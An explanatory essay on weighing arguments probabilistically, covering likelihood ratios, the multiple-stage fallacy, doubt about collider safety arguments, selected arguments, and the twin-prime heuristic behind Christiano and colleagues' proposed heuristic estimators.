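Suppose an accountant hands an investor a page of reasoning for the claim that Bernie Bankman's fund needs deposits to grow by 20% a year. The investor already has figures that settle whether the claim is true, but checking the page properly would take a day, and they have ten minutes. The commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue thought that limited minds are always in much the same position with Solomonoff's programs. For the investor, the page is evidence about whether the claim is true, as a witness's statement is evidence about a crime.

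### How far an argument should move a credence

Bayes' rule gives a natural measure of an argument's force, the likelihood ratio:

force = (chance of meeting such an argument if its conclusion is true) / (chance of meeting it if its conclusion is false)

Suppose the accountant would produce a page with no visible mistakes 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The force is then 80/10, or 8. If the investor's credence in the claim was 0.3, the odds were 3 to 7. Multiplying them by the force gives 24 to 7, which is a credence of about 0.77. If a careless accountant produced such a page for 40% of false claims, the force would be only 2, and the credence would rise only to 0.46.

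We can consider many similar arithmetical claims, some true and some false, and ask how often the accountant argues convincingly for each kind. This gives a practical answer to the seemingly odd question of what the accountant would have written if a settled piece of arithmetic had come out differently. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) gives a reason to consider groups of questions. For a single mathematical question, the best credence is just the right answer, 0 or 1, so we can only assess a method of setting credences over a whole set of questions.

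The strength of an argument then depends on which set we choose. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has imagined the abstract of a paper from around 2100, which gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 0.99999 of being true. MacFie thinks such probabilities would be partly subjective, because we can group the conjecture with other questions in more than one way.

### Steps and separate arguments

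Suppose the accountant's argument has five steps on the page, needs all of them, and each has a 0.9 chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If they all rely on the same bank statement and are right or wrong together, that chance is 0.9. If no two steps could be wrong at once, the chance of a mistake is 5 × 0.1, or 0.5, so the chance that all five are right is also 0.5.

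Separate arguments for the same conclusion can strengthen each other. Suppose another accountant reaches the same result from different records, and her argument has a force of 3. The odds rise from 24:7 to 72:7, and the investor's credence rises from 0.77 to 0.91. As with separate clues about fraud, the odds multiply like this only if the arguments are independent, so her argument would add nothing if she had copied the first accountant's spreadsheet.

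### Whether long arguments are weaker

Splitting an argument into steps that are easy to check can make it more reliable, even though people often distrust long arguments because each extra step could be wrong. If ten independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 90% of the time, while two steps with a 70% chance each will both be right only 49% of the time. Mathematicians make proofs more reliable by writing out steps that a shorter version would skip.

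The conclusion can be true even if one of the accountant's five steps is wrong, so the 0.59 probability that all five are right isn't a credence in the conclusion either. If the investor would still give the conclusion a credence of 0.3 after finding a mistake, their credence now should be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.3, or about 0.71.

Someone can make almost anything look improbable by listing many stages that it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* discusses an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two,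 but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the candidate has passed all the earlier stages. Estimating them this way is hard because passing several stages is itself evidence that the forecaster was wrong about the candidate. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a candidate's support is shallow and a 10% chance that it is solid. A candidate with shallow support has a 50% chance of passing each stage, and one with solid support has a 95% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is only about 55%. But the chance of passing all six is nearly 9%, and if the candidate passes four, the chance of passing the last two is 64%.

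Arbital lists other sources of error. A forecaster may treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Silver's final stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the overall probability just by adding stages. Silver's 2% may still have been a reasonable forecast at the time, since Trump's success surprised many people.

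Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional on the earlier stages, and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several surprises. But he pointed out that businesses use the same method to estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that it works better there than guessing the total. This is a good reply, although businesses can usually measure the steps, and nobody has data on reviving frozen people.

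*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which can come from counting possible routes. Someone who lists ten independent ways a fund could fail, and gives each a 5% chance, gets a 40% chance of failure overall. Adding more ways would raise the total, even if they were far-fetched. So the number of steps or routes is a poor guide to an argument's force. Better guides are how reliable each step is, which steps might fail together, and what would follow if one did.

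### When doubt about an argument exceeds the risk it computes

Some arguments conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that if a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

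P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also only one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more careful calculation of the one in a billion would hardly change the total.

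One in a thousand is a reasonable, or even low, estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study that estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Most serious flaws probably don't lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on calculating them correctly.

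An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The background theory can also be at fault. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

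Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

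The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions in space. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still reached a reassuring conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

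P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a case in which doubt about the argument makes no difference. Someone might have misunderstood how a lottery works, or the lottery might be rigged. But it is no more likely to be rigged in Bob's favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays the same. Doubt about a safety report does make a difference if a flaw in the report would remove the main reason for thinking that the disaster is improbable.

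Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 10,000, then P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They doubted that anyone could justify such a low figure without further argument. They didn't show that the true figure was higher, so their argument supports more analysis but not the conclusion that the collider was dangerous.

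The 2017 paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the collider's safety, once spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). It objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. A credence of 10^(−40) would require P(X|not A) × P(not A) to be that small too, and no human argument is reliable enough to guarantee that by itself.

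Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that their argument may be flawed, but someone with only 10% confidence in it would still raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

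Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce doubt about it. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate at once, that any stable ones would keep their electric charge, and that any stable and neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter, as old stars show. If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. But if arguments rely on the same physical theory, an error in that theory could make them fail together.

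### Arguments from people who would have found one anyway

Bankman's spokesperson is paid to give investors reasons to trust him. If the spokesperson would offer a persuasive argument 99% of the time when the fund is honest and 98% of the time when it is a fraud, the argument's force is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Every step in the argument may be correct, but the fact that the spokesperson offered it is almost no evidence of whether the fund is honest.

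Selection can weaken arguments even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten accountants independently examine the claim about deposits, and each would produce a convincing page 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the investor asked one of them at random, a convincing page would have a force of 8. But suppose a friend collects their work and passes on a convincing page whenever there is at least one. The investor will almost certainly receive one if the claim is true, and has a 65% chance of receiving one if it is false, so the page has a force of only about 1.5 unless the investor finds out what the other nine accountants concluded.

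An argument from a motivated source can even count against its conclusion. Suppose 90% of honest funds could show audited accounts, only 10% of frauds could, and a spokesperson who has such accounts always shows them. If Bankman's spokesperson talks only about past payouts, the investor can infer that there are probably no audited accounts. The odds that the fund is honest should fall by a factor of nine, so a credence of 0.5 falls to 0.1.

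### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

The investor had to guess how often accountants write convincing pages for false claims. Mathematicians often estimate unknown quantities more systematically, by assuming that things are unrelated until they find a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call this default the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Under this default, a mathematician who knows nothing about how two events are related estimates the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities.

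Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 aren't independent. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Both numbers are therefore odd half the time, not a quarter of the time as independence implies, so the estimate should double. The correction for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number, but the true chance is 1/3, because x and x + 2 are never both multiples of 3. The table applies these corrections in turn.

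| Prime divisor | Chance that it divides neither, if independent | Actual chance | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | – | – | – | 6,250 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 12,490 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 8,780 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 8,540 |
| All larger primes | – | – | × 0.966 | 8,250 |

The true number of pairs below one million is 8,169, so the final estimate is only 1% too high. The first estimate was 24% too low, and applying only the correction for even numbers makes it 53% too high. Every correction in the table is valid, but someone who heard only the one for even numbers would have a worse estimate than before.

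This estimate could be wrong in two ways. The first is chance, which matters in small ranges. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected method predicts one or two pairs, but there are four. The method could also leave out a connection between the numbers in a pair. Applied to primes that differ by 1, the uncorrected method again predicts about 6,250 pairs below one million, but the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

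The same reasoning implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. Christiano and colleagues stress that this probability covers only chance, not the possibility of a missed connection. It is P(X|A) in the notation for the colliders. Suppose a mathematician has a 2% credence that an overlooked connection matters, and would be undecided about the conjecture if it did. Her credence in the conjecture should be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

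Overlooked connections sometimes matter. The method predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but that they are very sparse, with about three where a and b are at most a million. A search finds none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. There are none because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, and there are no small solutions. Taking this into account, the estimated probability that solutions exist falls from 1 to 0.

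In other cases the method has done better than expert opinion. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The method predicts infinitely many solutions, but rare ones. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong, and the smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### What a general estimator must do

A computer can check a formal proof by following fixed rules. Christiano and colleagues would like a similar program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for arguments of this looser kind. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns its best estimate of the quantity based on those arguments. It doesn't have to find the arguments itself. They propose six properties it should have.

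1. **Constants.** If the quantity is simply the number 7, the estimate is 7.
2. **Addition.** The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
3. **Respect for proofs.** Once it has a proof that a quantity isn't negative, it never gives a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives.
4. **Irrelevance.** An argument that has nothing to do with the quantity doesn't change the estimate.
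5. **Order and repetition.** Hearing the same arguments twice, or in a different order, makes no difference.
6. **Independence.** Without a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six, and stated the conditions on irrelevance and independence only informally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names a 2012 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt, but Tao described the presumption of independence only in words, without turning it into an algorithm. A logical inductor would eventually come to rely on such arguments if they kept giving good predictions, but it has no rule for evaluating a new one.

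The best candidate in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, goes through a calculation step by step. It keeps track of averages and of whatever correlations the arguments point out, and assumes that all other relationships are absent. It has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The arguments establish that X has a correlation of 0.9 with Y, and so does Z, but nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. The average value of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

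6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × (correlation of X and Z).

If the method sets the unknown correlation to zero, its estimate is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Since X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, a better guess for the correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. That repair works here, but Christiano and colleagues don't know an efficient one for more complicated relationships. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would throw away information, and a simple version would break the rule for addition.

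Selected arguments can mislead any such estimator. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 90 numbers, of which 30 are +2 and 60 are −1, so the true total is 0. The estimator starts by assuming that each number averages 0, and an argument can reveal one number at a time. A promoter who reveals twenty of the +2s raises the estimate to 40. If a critic then reveals twenty of the −1s, the estimate falls only to 20, because the promoter's numbers are larger in magnitude. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite version in which such a debate drives the estimate up without limit, although the true total is finite. To correct for this, a reasoner would have to consider how the debaters chose their arguments, and the estimator doesn't have that information.

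### Unpredictable errors and open questions

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any digits, the estimator treats each one as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

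Before the estimator reads the first proof, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90. If it expected the proof to raise the estimate to 91, its estimate should already be 91. In general, its present estimate should equal its estimate of what it would conclude from a larger set of arguments. The same rule applies to a Bayesian's credences before new data arrive.

An estimator could satisfy this rule with a trick: detecting questions about its own future estimates and repeating its present one. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a test that doesn't depend on the estimator's predictions about itself. Over many problems of a given kind, the estimator's errors should average zero and be unrelated to certain easily computed quantities. This test rules out the trick but can be very hard to pass. For one problem about products of random quantities, finding a simple estimator that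 passes exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. In at least some cases, an estimator that passes approximately is much easier to find.

Nobody has proved that a good general estimator exists. Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that no mathematical pattern is a pure coincidence, so whenever a true statement looks almost impossible, some further argument makes it plausible. In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes seem to leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation, though Christiano and colleagues think it took many decades. They believe that most well-studied patterns now have heuristic explanations, but nobody can say exactly what counts as an explanation without a precise estimator.

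A working estimator would give an investor a credence for the claim that deposits must grow by 20% a year before anyone finished the calculation, and would revise it as arguments came in. But it would need a mathematical description of the fund, and the investor would still have to judge whether that description was right and why somebody had chosen to show them those arguments.
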